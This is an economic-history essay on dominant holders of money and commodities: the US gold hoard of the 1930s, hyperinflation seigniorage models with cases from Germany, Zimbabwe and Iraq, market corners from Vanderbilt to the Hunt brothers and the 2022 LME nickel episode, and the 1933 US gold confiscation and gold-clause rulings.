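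In *U.S.A. Gold Stocks* (1940), the journalists Alsop and Kintner compared Henry Morgenthau, the Treasury secretary, to a man who has put his fortune into antique shaving mugs. The man's own buying holds up the price of the mugs, so he would lose his fortune if he stopped. Morgenthau also could not choose his sellers, because if he had refused gold from Japan or the Soviet Union, they would have sold it in London and it would have reached him from there.

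Cutting the gold price to $25 an ounce would have taken $4.3 billion off the value of the $15 billion of gold that the Treasury held in 1939, about as much as it expected to spend on gold in four years. The larger the pile grew, the more a price cut would have cost, which is nearly the reverse of self-limiting accumulation. A government that never intends to sell can ignore a paper loss, but Goldenweiser also argued for continuing to buy because an abrupt stop would throw the exchange markets into chaos and hurt American business.

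### The argument over whether gold would stay money

By 1939 many Americans wondered what the gold was for. Frank Graham and Charles Whittlesey named their book *Golden Avalanche* after the inflow. A newspaper editorial, *The Monopoly on Gold*, calculated that the whole stock would make a bar 62 feet long, 20 feet wide and 20 feet high, and suggested that so much gold might become "economically valueless".

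The Senate's banking committee put the question to Morgenthau, who replied in a 25-page letter in March 1939. He wrote that there was no need to fear that gold would "cease to be the standard of value in international exchange" and leave the United States with more than half of the world's supply. The Timaru Herald's *Future of Gold* (1939) reported that he expected another billion dollars' worth of gold to arrive each year until conditions abroad settled, and that the president had no present intention of reducing the price. Morgenthau thought only an international recovery would spread the gold out again.

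Britain, which was selling gold to the Americans, was pleased. Its ambassador, Lindsay (1939), told London that the letter contained nothing new and reached the "satisfactory conclusion" that there was no acceptable alternative to buying gold.

The outbreak of war made the problem look worse. *Inflow of Gold*, a newspaper report from January 1940, described the fear that exhausted European countries would give up gold and trade by barter, as Germany had been doing. Some people proposed lending American gold to Europe and Latin America to prevent this. Others doubted that the borrowers would repay and suggested giving the gold away.

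Alsop and Kintner made the same point by comparing trade to poker. They wrote that after the war the United States would have won the great majority of the chips but would be unable to cash them in, because international trade would have stopped. They said it could then either make its gold into chairs for White House concerts or lend the other players new stakes.

Goldenweiser described the gold as "of little or no use to us now" and doubted that it would soon leave, since countries rebuilding after a war would want to buy goods rather than gold. He thought loans to stabilise their currencies were possible but would probably be small. He expected the hoard to remain a problem for a long time and perhaps to grow. He also questioned whether the United States would have been better off without it. If the country had kept the cotton and wheat it sold abroad, it might have had a surplus of those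 instead of gold, though it could also have used the same labour and materials to build cheap houses.

### New stakes, in dollars

Goldenweiser was right about what other countries would want, but he badly underestimated how much help they would get. From 1941 the United States sent its allies about $50 billion of weapons, food and other supplies under Lend-Lease. It lent Britain $3.75 billion in 1946, and then gave western Europe about $13 billion under the Marshall Plan. Nearly all of this help was in goods and dollars, and the United States kept most of its gold.

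Dollars could serve as the new stakes because of an agreement that 44 countries negotiated at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, in 1944. The members fixed their currencies against the dollar, and the United States promised to give foreign governments and central banks an ounce of gold for every $35. It was as if the housemate with 95 counters had kept them in a drawer and handed out notes, each good for one counter, so that the others could start trading again.

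The American gold stock peaked at about $24.6 billion in 1949. Europe and Japan then recovered, earned more dollars than they wanted to keep, and exchanged some of them for gold. By August 1971 the United States had only about $10 billion of gold left, far less than the dollars that foreign governments and central banks could have exchanged for it. On 15 August President Nixon closed the "gold window", meaning he stopped exchanging their dollars for gold.

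The system broke down because the United States, the dominant holder of gold, had made too many promises to pay out gold. Its gold stock had started to shrink more than twenty years earlier. Foreigners still went on using dollars, and the United States and the other holders kept the gold they had.

### Why gold did not become worthless

The fixed official price of $35 an ounce protected the American gold hoard from a crash but not from inflation. Consumer prices nearly tripled between 1940 and 1971, so by the end of that period an ounce bought only about a third as much at the official price. The market price later peaked at about $850 in January 1980 and passed $4,000 in October 2025. By 2025, American consumer prices were about 23 times as high as in 1940, when Goldenweiser was worrying about the gold, so an ounce bought roughly five times as much as it had in his day.

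The long recovery after 1971 provides little evidence about dominant holders, because there no longer was one. By then the United States owned only about a quarter of the world's official gold. The French accumulation and the American one up to the early 1950s are the most relevant periods.

Gold probably held its value in the American period mainly because the Treasury was committed to buying it at $35 an ounce. In the search models, a large trader that always accepts a currency can make everyone else willing to accept it, and the Treasury's offer had a similar effect. A Swedish central banker could take gold without wondering whether the British would want it, because the Americans would. But the Treasury paid for gold with dollars, which it could borrow or create. The housemate with 95 counters can't support the price of counters by buying them with counters, and would need to offer something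 else, like the washing machine.

Lending reserves back to the countries that had lost them explains the revival of trade better than it explains the value of gold. Gold became more valuable while France was accumulating it, even though France lent other countries very little of what they needed. If the United States had given no help after 1945, Europe might have bartered for longer, but central banks that still had some gold would not necessarily have abandoned it.

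Demand from outside the monetary system was too small in 1937 to absorb the American hoard at $35 an ounce. But industry and jewellers would have used more gold at a lower price, so its price had a floor somewhere above zero. Plastic counters and ledger entries have no such demand to support their value. Hamilton quotes the economist Richard Cooper, who found that the French public bought gold on a massive scale between 1931 and 1933, while their central bank was doing the same. After 1971, private savers like these largely replaced governments in setting the price.

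The alternatives to gold were also poor. Several European countries had gone through ruinous inflation in the early 1920s, and then Britain and the United States devalued the two main reserve currencies. Governments used paper money at home but were reluctant to store their wealth in one another's currencies. If they had all trusted some other asset, the American gold hoard would have been in much more danger of losing its value.

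The case refutes the claim that people will stop accepting a resource once somebody owns most of it. It does not show what would happen at a share of 95 per cent, because even in September 1940 other countries still held almost a third of the world's monetary gold and so had a stake in its value. Most of them also had little reason to fear the United States, and many of their citizens had sent their savings there for safety. They might have been much keener to make the gold worthless if they had seen its holder as a threat.

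## Governments that printed too much money

A government that issues paper money can print as much as it likes and use it to pay for coal, soldiers and salaries, whereas French and American officials could collect gold but not make it. Economists call the goods and services a government obtains by printing money seigniorage.

Suppose the six housemates share 100 counters, and one of them finds a shop selling identical ones for almost nothing. She buys 100 more and spends them all on dinners. If prices double as a result, her new counters buy what 50 used to, and everyone else's savings lose half their value. Another 100 would buy only what 33 used to. If the others expect prices to keep rising and so keep fewer counters, she gets even less.

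### The most an issuer can collect

In 1956 the economist Phillip Cagan published a study of seven hyperinflations, which he defined as beginning when prices rise by more than 50 per cent in a month. He assumed that people hold less money when they expect it to lose value faster:

M / P = e^(−απ)

M is the amount of money, P is the price level, and π is expected inflation per month. M / P is what all the money will buy, measured as a fraction of what people would hold if prices were stable. e is about 2.718, and α measures how strongly people react to expected inflation. If α is 5, an extra percentage point of expected monthly inflation makes people cut their holdings by about 5 per cent.

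Now suppose the issuer creates money at a steady rate and people come to expect the inflation that results. Prices then rise as fast as the money supply, and each month the issuer collects

revenue = π × e^(−απ)

Inflation works like a tax in this formula, with π as the tax rate and e^(−απ) as the wealth it applies to. The derivative of revenue with respect to π is e^(−απ) × (1 − απ), which is positive when π is below 1/α and negative above it. Revenue is therefore highest at a steady inflation rate of 1/α, or 20 per cent a month when α is 5.

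| Monthly inflation | Money people hold (stable prices = 100) | Monthly revenue | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 78 | 3.9 | 53% |
| 10% | 61 | 6.1 | 82% |
| 20% | 37 | 7.4 | 100% |
| 40% | 14 | 5.4 | 74% |
| 100% | 0.7 | 0.7 | 9% |

The rates in this table compound continuously, so 100 per cent means prices multiply by about 2.7 in a month. At that rate, the government collects about a tenth as much as it would at 20 per cent, because people hold almost no money for it to tax.

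A government that cared only about revenue would stop at the peak. Cagan estimated α for each of his episodes and found that the average inflation rate was well beyond it every time. His figures, in ordinary monthly percentages, are:

| Episode | α | Best steady rate | Average actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, 1921–22 | 8.55 | 12% | 47% |
| Russia, 1921–24 | 3.06 | 39% | 57% |
| Germany, 1922–23 | 5.46 | 20% | 322% |
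| Poland, 1923–24 | 2.30 | 54% | 81% |
| Hungary, 1923–24 | 8.70 | 12% | 46% |
| Greece, 1943–44 | 4.09 | 28% | 365% |
| Hungary, 1945–46 | 3.63 | 32% | 19,800% |

### Why governments went past the best rate

The formula for steady revenue applies only once people's expectations have caught up with inflation. Cagan assumed that this happens gradually, with people closing part of the gap between expected and actual inflation each month. Suppose that α = 5 again, that people expect inflation of 20 per cent a month, and that they close a tenth of the gap each month. If the issuer suddenly raises money creation to 100 per cent a month, it at first collects five times the best steady revenue, because people still hold as much money as before. After about two and a half months, it collects less per month than it did at 20 per cent. But its total revenue remains higher for about eight months than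 if it had stayed at 20 per cent.

A government that might fall within six months could therefore gain by printing money faster than the best rate, and one that has to pay an army this week may not plan even six months ahead.

Some governments need more revenue than any steady rate of money creation can raise. *Budget Deficits, Stability, and the Monetary Dynamics of Hyperinflation* (Kiguel, 1989) studies a government that prints whatever it needs to cover a fixed real deficit. With α at 5, the most it can raise steadily is 7.4 per cent of the money people would hold if prices were stable. If it needs 8 per cent, it creates money faster, people cut their holdings, and it has to create money faster still. Its revenue stays the same, while inflation costs money holders more and more.

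Kiguel wanted to explain how this could happen without people repeatedly making the same forecasting mistake. If people foresee inflation perfectly and immediately adjust how much money they hold, Cagan's model oddly implies that an excessive deficit leads to accelerating deflation. Kiguel's model produces accelerating inflation because people foresee it but take time to adjust their holdings.

A temporary rise in the deficit can do lasting damage in this model. Suppose a government has a deficit of 6 per cent, which it can finance with steady inflation of about 10 per cent a month. During a war the deficit rises to 8 per cent, and people eventually cut their money holdings to a tenth of the stable-price level. With α at 5, Kiguel's equations imply that returning to a deficit of 6 per cent won't stop inflation from accelerating, and that the government now has to cut the deficit below about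 4.6 per cent.

Inflation also makes the deficit worse, because people pay many taxes weeks or months after they earn the income. If prices rise by 50 per cent a month, a tax payment made two months later is worth only 44 per cent of its original value, and the government has to print the difference.

### Whether revenue really falls

The downward slope in Cagan's curve may come from his formula rather than his data. *The Monetary Dynamics of Hyperinflation Reconsidered* (Benati, 2023) examines 20 hyperinflations, from revolutionary France to Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro. In nearly all of them, seigniorage rose with the rate of money creation, even at extreme rates. Benati points out that Cagan's formula produces a peak whatever the estimate of α. Cagan also left out some of the last months in Germany, Greece and post-war Hungary. Those months did not fit his formula and were the most extreme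 in his data.

Benati prefers a formula in which people's money holdings are proportional to π^(−η). Revenue is then proportional to π^(1−η), so it always rises with inflation if η is less than 1. He estimates η at 0.50 to 0.55 for all 20 episodes together. If η is 0.5, raising inflation from 20 to 100 per cent a month multiplies revenue by about 2.2, whereas in Cagan's formula with α = 5 it cuts revenue by nine-tenths. His estimates for the ten most extreme episodes are higher, at 0.79 to 0.93. If η is 0.9, the same increase in inflation raises revenue by only 17 per cent.

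Benati recounts that when the economist Thomas Sargent re-estimated α from Cagan's data in 1977, even with Cagan's own formula, his estimates were too imprecise to rule out that governments had been at the peak all along.

Benati's findings don't prove that a government could keep raising its revenue forever. Monthly figures include the windfall from catching people by surprise, which is largest just after money creation speeds up. He also thinks η probably rises with inflation, so revenue may peak at inflation rates that no country has reached. But if he is roughly right, these governments had no drop in revenue to give them a reason to stop.

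### Germany, 1921–23

In May 1921 the Allies set Germany's reparations at 132 billion gold marks. The German government was already running large deficits, which it covered partly by borrowing newly created marks from the central bank, the Reichsbank. Many foreigners bought marks hoping they would recover, so Germans received dollars and pounds for a currency that was losing value. In 1924 an Allied committee under the British banker Reginald McKenna estimated that foreigners had lost more than 7 billion gold marks on German bank balances.

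Foreigners were the first to abandon the mark. In June 1922 a committee of bankers declined to recommend an international loan to Germany, and two weeks later right-wing extremists murdered the foreign minister, Walther Rathenau. A dollar cost about 320 marks in June and about 7,600 in December. German businesses increasingly set their prices in dollars or gold marks. In October the government banned domestic payments in foreign currency.

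In January 1923 French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main coal and steel region, to enforce reparations. The German government paid workers there to stay on strike, and its deficit rose sharply. Benati notes that inflation had been very high until then but not explosive. He suggests that the shock pushed Germany past a tipping point, beyond which inflation accelerates even though some steady rate of inflation could have covered the deficit. In Kiguel's model, by contrast, inflation could have accelerated because no steady rate could have covered it.

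Most shoppers had no dollars, so they needed other substitutes. During the summer and autumn, many farmers refused to sell food for marks. Towns and companies issued emergency notes, some backed by gold or rye, and in August the government issued bonds tied to the dollar, in amounts small enough to use as money. Workers still received wages in marks and hurried to spend them. People first stopped saving in marks, then stopped setting prices in them, and only then began to refuse them as payment.

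German prices rose much faster at the end of the hyperinflation than before. In the data that Benati takes from Cagan, prices rose by less than about 17 per cent in half of the months from September 1920 to November 1923, but rose about 360-fold in the worst month. So for much of the period, inflation was below the steady rate that Cagan calculated would raise the most revenue for the German government.

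In November 1923 the German government introduced a new currency, the Rentenmark, worth a trillion old marks, and the Reichsbank stopped lending to the government. Prices soon stabilised. Sargent argued in *The Ends of Four Big Inflations* (1982) that the way Germany, Austria, Hungary and Poland stopped their inflations is hard to reconcile with the idea that inflation has its own momentum. He thought it fitted better with people changing their expectations when they saw a real change of policy. If he was right, slow learning may explain less of the earlier overprinting than Cagan thought.

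### Zimbabwe, 1997–2009

The Zimbabwe dollar began to lose value rapidly in the last quarter of 1997, according to *Inflation dynamics in a dollarised economy*. The economy shrank by 40 per cent between 2000 and 2007, which left the government less to tax. The central bank also took on spending that would normally go through the government's budget. The International Monetary Fund (2009) put this spending at US$1.1 billion, and its staff blamed it for fuelling the hyperinflation that had started in March 2007.

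In mid-2007 the government ordered shops to cut their prices by about half, and many ran out of goods. Most businesses could not legally charge in foreign currency. But people who traded across the border or had relatives abroad could get US dollars and South African rand, and they were the first to stop relying on the local currency. Some people used fuel coupons as money. Annual inflation reached 200 million per cent in July 2008.

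The central bank began to license some shops to charge in foreign currency that September. By late 2008, according to the IMF's *Zimbabwe*, people had stopped using the Zimbabwe dollar in transactions. The central bank still issued a 100-trillion-dollar note in January 2009. The government officially adopted a system of several foreign currencies in February, after people had almost completed the switch on their own.

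Zimbabweans could switch currencies more easily than the townspeople in the search models, because the US dollar was already useful in other countries. A shopkeeper in Harare who accepted US dollars could spend them on imports even if her neighbours still wanted local money. The housemates could not spend their matchsticks outside the house.

Germany and Zimbabwe banned foreign currency, but their own currencies still failed. The bans probably let the governments keep paying people for a while longer in notes that were losing value.

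### Notes that no government supported

While the Iraqi government was printing money in the 1990s, people in the country's Kurdish north went on using notes that it had cancelled. King (2004) describes this in *The institutions of monetary policy*. In May 1993 Saddam Hussein's government announced that it would withdraw the 25-dinar note, then the largest in circulation, and replace it with a new one printed in Iraq. People had three weeks to exchange their notes. Residents of the north, which was outside Saddam's control, held about five-sevenths of the notes but had no opportunity to exchange them.

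They called their old notes "Swiss" dinars because the British company that printed them had used plates made in Switzerland. Nobody had issued any since 1989, no central bank backed them, and no law obliged anyone to accept them.

In the rest of Iraq, the face value of cash in circulation rose from 22 billion dinars at the end of 1991 to 584 billion four years later. The new notes were also easy to forge, unlike the Swiss notes. By the time Saddam fell in 2003, a Swiss dinar was worth about 300 new ones.

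The Swiss dinar's value depended on politics as well as scarcity. It rose from about 18 to the US dollar in May 2002 to about 6 a year later, as people came to expect an invasion. King attributes the rise to expectations that the north would stay separate from Saddam's Iraq and that a new authority would eventually back the notes. In July 2003 the occupation authorities announced that they would exchange both currencies for a new one, valuing one Swiss dinar at 150 Saddam dinars.

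Some holders of the Swiss dinar were betting on redemption, so it is not a pure example of money that people accept only because others do. But it had already circulated for nine years when its value began to rise sharply in 2002, and it seems unlikely that shopkeepers took it in 1994 because of a promise nobody had yet made. Withdrawing official support evidently did less damage to a currency than printing too much of it.

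### Printing money and hoarding it

Hyperinflations are poor evidence that a hoarder would destroy a currency. A government that prints money gives up almost nothing for each new note, and it makes notes more plentiful. A rich collector could have bought up most of the Swiss dinars, but would have had to offer something in return for each one, and the remaining notes would have become scarcer. In the search models, only a surplus of coins is enough on its own to make people refuse them.

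A government that prints money can keep raising prices by printing more, but a hoarder can raise them only once, by spending its hoard. If the housemate with 95 counters spends them all, the number in circulation rises from 5 to 100. Prices might rise twentyfold, but they would then stop rising unless someone found more counters.

A government that prints money is also better protected from the currency's collapse than a hoarder, because it gets goods for its notes as soon as it spends them, while the hoarder still has savings in the currency when other people abandon it. Printing too much eventually limits itself, since a government can't buy anything with notes that everybody refuses. But in Germany and Zimbabwe this happened only after the government had taken a great deal from people who held its money or had lent to it.

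Germany's domestic war debt of about 154 billion marks was worth roughly 15 pfennigs in Rentenmarks by the end of 1923. A 1925 law gave bondholders back a small part of what they had lost. Zimbabwe's government didn't buy back its old currency until 2015, when it offered a flat US$5 for any bank account holding up to 175 quadrillion Zimbabwe dollars.

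## Cornering a market and the rule changes that follow

A trader who tries to buy most of the silver in a market drives up the price by buying. Cornering the market is a way to profit despite that. The trader buys nearly all of something that other people have promised to deliver, then sets the price they must pay to get out of those promises.

### How a corner works

People make such promises when they bet that a price will fall. A short seller borrows a share and sells it, hoping to buy it back for less before the lender wants it returned. In a futures market, someone can agree to deliver silver in March without owning any. Producers and dealers also sell futures to protect themselves in case the metal they own becomes cheaper.

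Suppose an exchange's warehouses hold 100 tonnes of a metal that costs $10,000 a tonne.

1. A trader buys 90 tonnes. The price rises along the way, so the average cost is $12,000.
2. The trader also buys futures contracts for 50 tonnes at $12,000. The sellers can find only 10 tonnes to deliver.
3. For the other 40 tonnes, the sellers have to pay whatever the trader asks. At $30,000 a tonne, the trader gains 40 × $18,000 = $720,000.
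4. The trader now owns all 100 tonnes, and nobody urgently needs them. Selling them pushes the price down to an average of $8,000, for a loss of $400,000.

The trader makes $320,000, all of it from people who owe delivery. If the contracts had covered only 30 tonnes, the same steps would have lost $40,000.

The housemates can switch from counters to matchsticks, but someone who has sold nickel for delivery in March can't deliver copper instead. The trader's metal is a physical resource, but the $720,000 depends on an exchange or a court holding the sellers to their contracts.

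### What it costs to buy or sell a lot

Large investors usually split an order into many small ones. For the whole order, *The "double" square-root law* (2025) gives the average price impact, or how far the trading itself moves the price, as

price change = Y × σ × √(Q / V)

Q is the order size, V is the market's daily trading volume, and σ is the daily volatility, roughly the size of a typical day's price movement. Y is a constant near 1. If someone buys ten days' volume of a share with a daily volatility of 2 per cent, and Y is 1, the price rises by 2% × √10, or about 6 per cent. *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* (2021) puts Y at about 0.5 for American shares, which would make the rise about 3 per cent.

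*Anomalous price impact and the critical nature of liquidity in financial markets* (2011) reports this pattern across different kinds of assets and trading styles since the mid-1990s. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026) finds that a square root fits 178 days of trading in Apple shares much better than a straight line does.

Under this rule, each further purchase raises the price by less. Buying the first day's volume raises the price by 2 per cent, and buying the tenth adds only another 0.3 percentage points. If a company's shares change hands about once a year (250 trading days), the formula implies that someone could buy every share while raising the price by only 32 per cent. This is absurd, because the last few owners could demand almost any price.

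*The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* limits the rule to orders that are a small part of trading and are filled at a moderate pace. A buyer who kept to a tenth of the daily volume would need 100 trading days to buy ten days' worth of volume. A dominant holder also can't count on others to trade as usual. Brunnermeier and Pedersen (2002) model a trader who is forced to sell. Other traders sell first and buy back later, so the price falls further than it otherwise would and the forced seller gets less.

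### Fourteen corners

Allen, Litov and Mei (2004), in *Large Investors, Price Manipulation, and Limits to Arbitrage*, studied 14 well-known American corners between 1863 and 1980. They took most of the cases from a stock market chronology, checked them against other histories, and collected prices by hand from old newspapers. They count ten of the corners as successes and four as failures.

They count a corner as successful if someone controlled nearly all the available supply and could dictate the price. They did not calculate anyone's profits. They infer that corners were profitable from the fact that people kept attempting them until the authorities outlawed them, but people also keep gambling at casinos, where most of them lose money. Famous corners are also an unrepresentative sample, since many attempts probably failed before anyone noticed.

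On average, prices rose by 3.3 per cent a day in the run-up to a corner and fell by 2.9 per cent a day over the following ten days. Trading also fell sharply after some corners. Daily trading in shares of Northern Pacific, a railway company, fell from about 119,000 shares to fewer than 1,000. Anyone who still had a large holding to sell would have found few buyers.

| Corner | What happened |
|---|---|
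| Harlem Railway, 1863 | Cornelius Vanderbilt secretly bought all the shares, and short sellers paid him $179 for each one they owed |
| Erie Railroad, March 1868 | A director turned hidden bonds into new shares and flooded the market, after Vanderbilt had spent $7 million |
| Gold, 1869 | The US government sold gold, and the price fell from 160 to 140 in a day |
| Northwestern railway, 1872 | The price rose from $80 to $230 in a few days, and short sellers settled at that price |
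| Northern Pacific, 1901 | Two groups fighting for control cornered the shares by accident, and the price touched $1,000 |
| Stutz Motor, 1920 | The New York Stock Exchange suspended trading, and short sellers settled at $550 |
| Piggly Wiggly, 1923 | The exchange delisted the company and let short sellers settle cheaply |

Some winners settled for less than they could have demanded. In a second Harlem corner in 1864, Vanderbilt and his allies owned 137,000 shares of a company that had issued only 110,000, because short sellers had sold them 27,000 shares that did not exist. He reportedly planned to push the price to $1,000, but settled at $285 after learning that his plan would bankrupt almost every broker on Wall Street. The winners of the Northern Pacific corner accepted $150 a share the day after the price had touched $1,000. Even a ruthless holder has a reason to limit the price, because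 a bankrupt short seller can't pay.

Jay Gould, who led the gold corner, suspected that the government was about to intervene. He secretly sold his gold before the intervention while urging his friends to keep buying.

Allan Ryan cornered Stutz Motor and won a settlement of $550 a share, but he had borrowed heavily to buy the stock and still went bankrupt in 1922. After his corner, the exchange gave itself the power to postpone deliveries. That power removes the third step of a corner, because sellers who can deliver next month don't have to pay $30,000 today. Allen and colleagues found only two corners on the exchange after 1920, and one of them was unplanned.

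The published version of the study, Allen, Litov and Mei (2006), adds a model in which corners can happen even when everyone behaves rationally. Short sellers may accept the risk of being caught in a corner because they make enough money the rest of the time.

### The Hunt brothers' silver

Bunker and Herbert Hunt, sons of a Texas oil tycoon, became convinced in the early 1970s that silver was too cheap at about $2 an ounce. *The Silver Crisis of 1980* (1982), a report by the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how they bought it. By January 1980 the brothers and a company they had set up with two Saudi investors held 195 million ounces, or about 15 per cent of the world's estimated stocks. About half of their holding was in futures contracts.

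| Date | Price per ounce | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 31 July 1979 | about $9 | The Hunts and their company hold 123 million ounces |
| 31 December | $34.45 | They hold 195 million ounces |
| 17 January 1980 | $48.70 | The price passes $50 during the day |
| 21 January | about $44 | New York's Commodity Exchange (Comex) bans new positions |
| 22 January | $34 | |
| 10 March | $29.75 | The price starts to fall again |
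| 27 March | $10.80 | Brokers sell off the Hunts' contracts |

Fifteen per cent of the world's silver could be enough to corner the market because sellers on Comex could deliver only silver in warehouses that the exchange had licensed. Berkovitz (2010), in *Speculative Position Limits and Metals*, reports that the Hunts and another group of traders owned more than half of that silver. Their contracts for March delivery came to another 122 per cent of it. High prices brought out family heirlooms and old coins, but refiners had to turn these into bars before sellers could deliver them. Portland State University's *The Hunt Family Silver Venture* records that the fee for refining an ounce rose from 10 cents to $4.

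On 7 January, Comex limited each trader to 2,000 silver contracts, or 10 million ounces. The Hunts and their company had about 19,350 contracts on Comex and a Chicago exchange combined. The price kept rising until it peaked on 17 January. On 21 January, when the price had slipped to about $44, Comex allowed speculators only to close existing positions. Silver fell by $10 the next day.

Falling prices were dangerous for the Hunts because they had bought so much with borrowed money. With a deposit of $30,000, a buyer could hold a futures contract for silver worth more than $170,000. Each time the price rose by $1, the Hunts and their company received about $97 million in cash, and each time it fell by $1, they had to pay about as much. In February, Comex doubled the deposit for positions as large as those the Hunts held at some brokers.

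The Hunts kept buying anyway. In mid-January they had agreed to pay more than $1 billion for another 28.5 million ounces, with $434 million due on 31 March. Their silver loans grew from $522 million to $1.4 billion in ten weeks. Barclays refused to lend them more, partly because selling so much silver after a default might push the price too low to cover the loan. At January's peak their silver was worth $9.8 billion on paper, but they could never have sold it for that much.

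In late March they told their brokers they could not pay. They owed about $1.75 billion, not counting further demands for cash on their futures. A $1.1 billion loan from a group of banks, arranged through the family's oil company, rescued them and probably some of the brokers.

At $10.80, silver was still useful and cost more than it had the previous July. Without debts, the Hunts would still have lost money on the silver they had bought at $36, but they could have kept all their silver and waited.

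### The nickel trades that an exchange cancelled

In March 2022 the price of nickel on the London Metal Exchange (LME) rose from just under $30,000 a tonne to more than $100,000 in little over a day. Some LME managers suspected that traders who had bet on a fall were rushing to buy before their losses grew. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2025) concluded that the biggest cause was very large positions outside the exchange, which the LME could not see. The notice did not describe a deliberate corner, but people who owed nickel faced a problem similar to the one a corner creates.

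The LME's clearing house stands between every buyer and seller and collects deposits to cover their possible losses. The Court of Appeal's *Elliott Associates LP v The London Metal Exchange* (2024) explains that at the new prices, the LME's members would have had to raise about $19.75 billion at short notice, and the exchange feared that several would default. It suspended nickel trading at 8.15 on the morning of 8 March. Just after noon, it cancelled every nickel trade made since midnight, worth $12 billion in total according to Insurance Journal (2023). Trades from the day before, when the price had already risen by more than 65 per cent, remained valid.

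The hedge fund Elliott had expected nickel to rise since 2021 and had bought options to purchase it at $23,000 to $27,000. It sold nickel on the night of the spike and said the cancellation cost it $456 million. Elliott and the trading firm Jane Street sued. In November 2023 the High Court ruled that the LME could cancel trades in exceptional circumstances and did not have to consult the traders first.

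Elliott appealed and lost in October 2024. According to Linklaters' *Where public law and commercial contracts collide*, the judges accepted that Elliott's trades were property under human rights law. But the contracts had given the LME the power to cancel the trades from the start, so Elliott's claim to a profit depended on the exchange letting them stand, and cancelling them did not infringe its rights.

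The LME was partly responsible for the price it refused to honour. Staff in Hong Kong had switched off its automatic limits on price movements at 4.49 that morning without telling senior managers, and nickel rose from $60,000 to $101,365 in the next 80 minutes. The FCA fined the exchange £9.2 million. The LME now limits daily price changes to 15 per cent (Clifford Chance, *FCA LME fine highlights disorderly market control weaknesses*, 2025) and requires weekly reports of positions held outside the exchange. On the evening before the cancellation, it had also allowed sellers to defer delivery, much as the New York Stock Exchange had decided to do after the Stutz corner.

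### Did the market or the rules defeat the Hunts?

Herbert Hunt blamed the exchanges. In The New American's *W. Herbert Hunt on the Great Silver Swindle*, he argues that higher deposits drove out small buyers while position limits forced large traders to sell, which left him "a seller without buyers". Several officials who voted for the rules, or their employers, had bet that silver would fall. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates American futures markets, reviewed the votes and found no evidence proving a conflict of interest. In 1985 the commission accused the Hunts of manipulating the price.

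The timing partly supports him. Silver fell by about $38 between 17 January and 27 March, and about $15 of that came by the day after Comex banned new positions. But the limits of 7 January did not stop the price from rising by $10 in the week before the peak. Half the fall, about $19, came after 10 March, by which time the exchanges had gone five weeks without announcing a major new restriction. By then industry was using much less silver, new supplies were arriving, and banks were turning the Hunts away.

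The rules still mattered in March because they kept out speculators who might have bought the Hunts' silver. But the high price was driving away customers and attracting sellers, and the Hunts needed ever more borrowed money to hold it up, so it would probably have fallen eventually without any rule change. Something similar had happened in 1974, when their buying helped push silver to $6.70 and Mexico ended the rise by selling 55 million ounces.

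The older failures support the same conclusion. Newly issued shares defeated Vanderbilt's Erie corner, and another Erie corner failed in 1872 because Gould could deliver the shares he owed. Official action ended only the gold and silver corners, and the action against the gold corner was a sale of gold. A corner therefore has the best chance when nobody can produce more of the asset before delivery is due and the holder can afford to keep it afterwards.

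Who would lose also matters. Vanderbilt's victims in the Harlem corners included city councillors and state legislators, while Ryan's included prominent members of the stock exchange. In 1980 and 2022, the losses threatened the firms that everyone else traded through. Comex even cut its deposit requirements by a third in March 1980, after one of the Hunts' brokers asked for help.

A trader who foresees a rule change has a reason to hold back. In the metal example, suppose the exchange might let the sellers out of their contracts at $12,000. If it did, the trader would lose the $720,000 gain but still take the $400,000 loss on the hoard. If the trader cares only about expected profit, the corner is worthwhile only when the chance of intervention is below 44 per cent. That chance probably rises with the number of people the corner would ruin.

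A trader can also respond by making a large holding harder to see. Twenty-one members of the Hunt family and related companies held or traded silver that winter through about 20 brokers. Comex told brokers to count the main family accounts together only on 23 January, six days after the price peaked.

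## How governments seize, freeze or cancel large holdings

Exchanges could hurt the Hunts by changing the rules on silver contracts. Governments have similar power over far more property, because they decide which contracts courts enforce, which notes count as legal tender and whose instructions a bank may follow. Officials have to find a physical resource and carry it away, but they can often take a claim just by refusing to enforce it. The United States used both methods in 1933.

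### American gold, 1933–35

On 5 April 1933, President Roosevelt signed Executive Order 6102, which required Americans to hand in their gold coins, bars and certificates by 1 May. Each person could keep $100 in gold coin, and the order exempted rare coins and gold for industry. Anyone who kept more risked a fine of $10,000 or ten years in prison. The Federal Reserve Banks paid $20.67 an ounce for the gold. When the government raised the price to $35 the following January, the Treasury, which by then owned the gold, made a paper profit of about $2.8 billion.

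Officials could easily reach gold in a bank. Frederick Barber Campbell, a New York lawyer, had 27 bars in a vault at Chase National Bank, which refused to return them. He sued, and a judge agreed that the wrong official had signed the order. The government then issued a new order and took the gold. Coins at home were much harder to find. In January 1934 officials compiling statistics wrote off $287 million in gold coins that had never come back, though people had lost some of them or taken them abroad.

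Cancelling promises of gold required no search at all. Many American bonds had a gold clause, which entitled the lender to gold dollars of a fixed weight or their equivalent. On 5 June 1933 Congress declared these clauses void, in old contracts as well as new ones. A railway bondholder named Norman then presented a coupon for $22.50 and demanded what the same weight of gold now cost:

22.50 × 35 / 20.67 = $38.10

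The Supreme Court ruled against him by five votes to four in February 1935. It held that private parties could not put their contracts beyond Congress's power over the currency. Debts with gold clauses came to at least $75 billion. Enforcing the clauses would have increased those debts by about $52 billion, nearly as much as the country produced in 1933.

The government's own promises raised a harder problem. John Perry owned a $10,000 government bond payable in gold and asked for $16,931.25. The Court held that Congress had no right to break the government's word, but awarded Perry nothing extra. He had to prove a loss, and he couldn't have sold the gold freely because the government had already banned private trading in it. Roosevelt had drafted a speech saying he would not obey if the Court ruled the other way.

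Breaking these promises seems to have done little lasting harm to American credit. Kroszner (1998), in *Is It Better to Forgive than to Receive?*, found that both corporate bonds and shares rose in price after the rulings. Lenders apparently gained more from having solvent borrowers than they lost by giving up the gold. Edwards, Longstaff and Garcia Marin (2015), in *The U.S. Debt Restructuring of 1933*, found that the Treasury could still sell new bonds.

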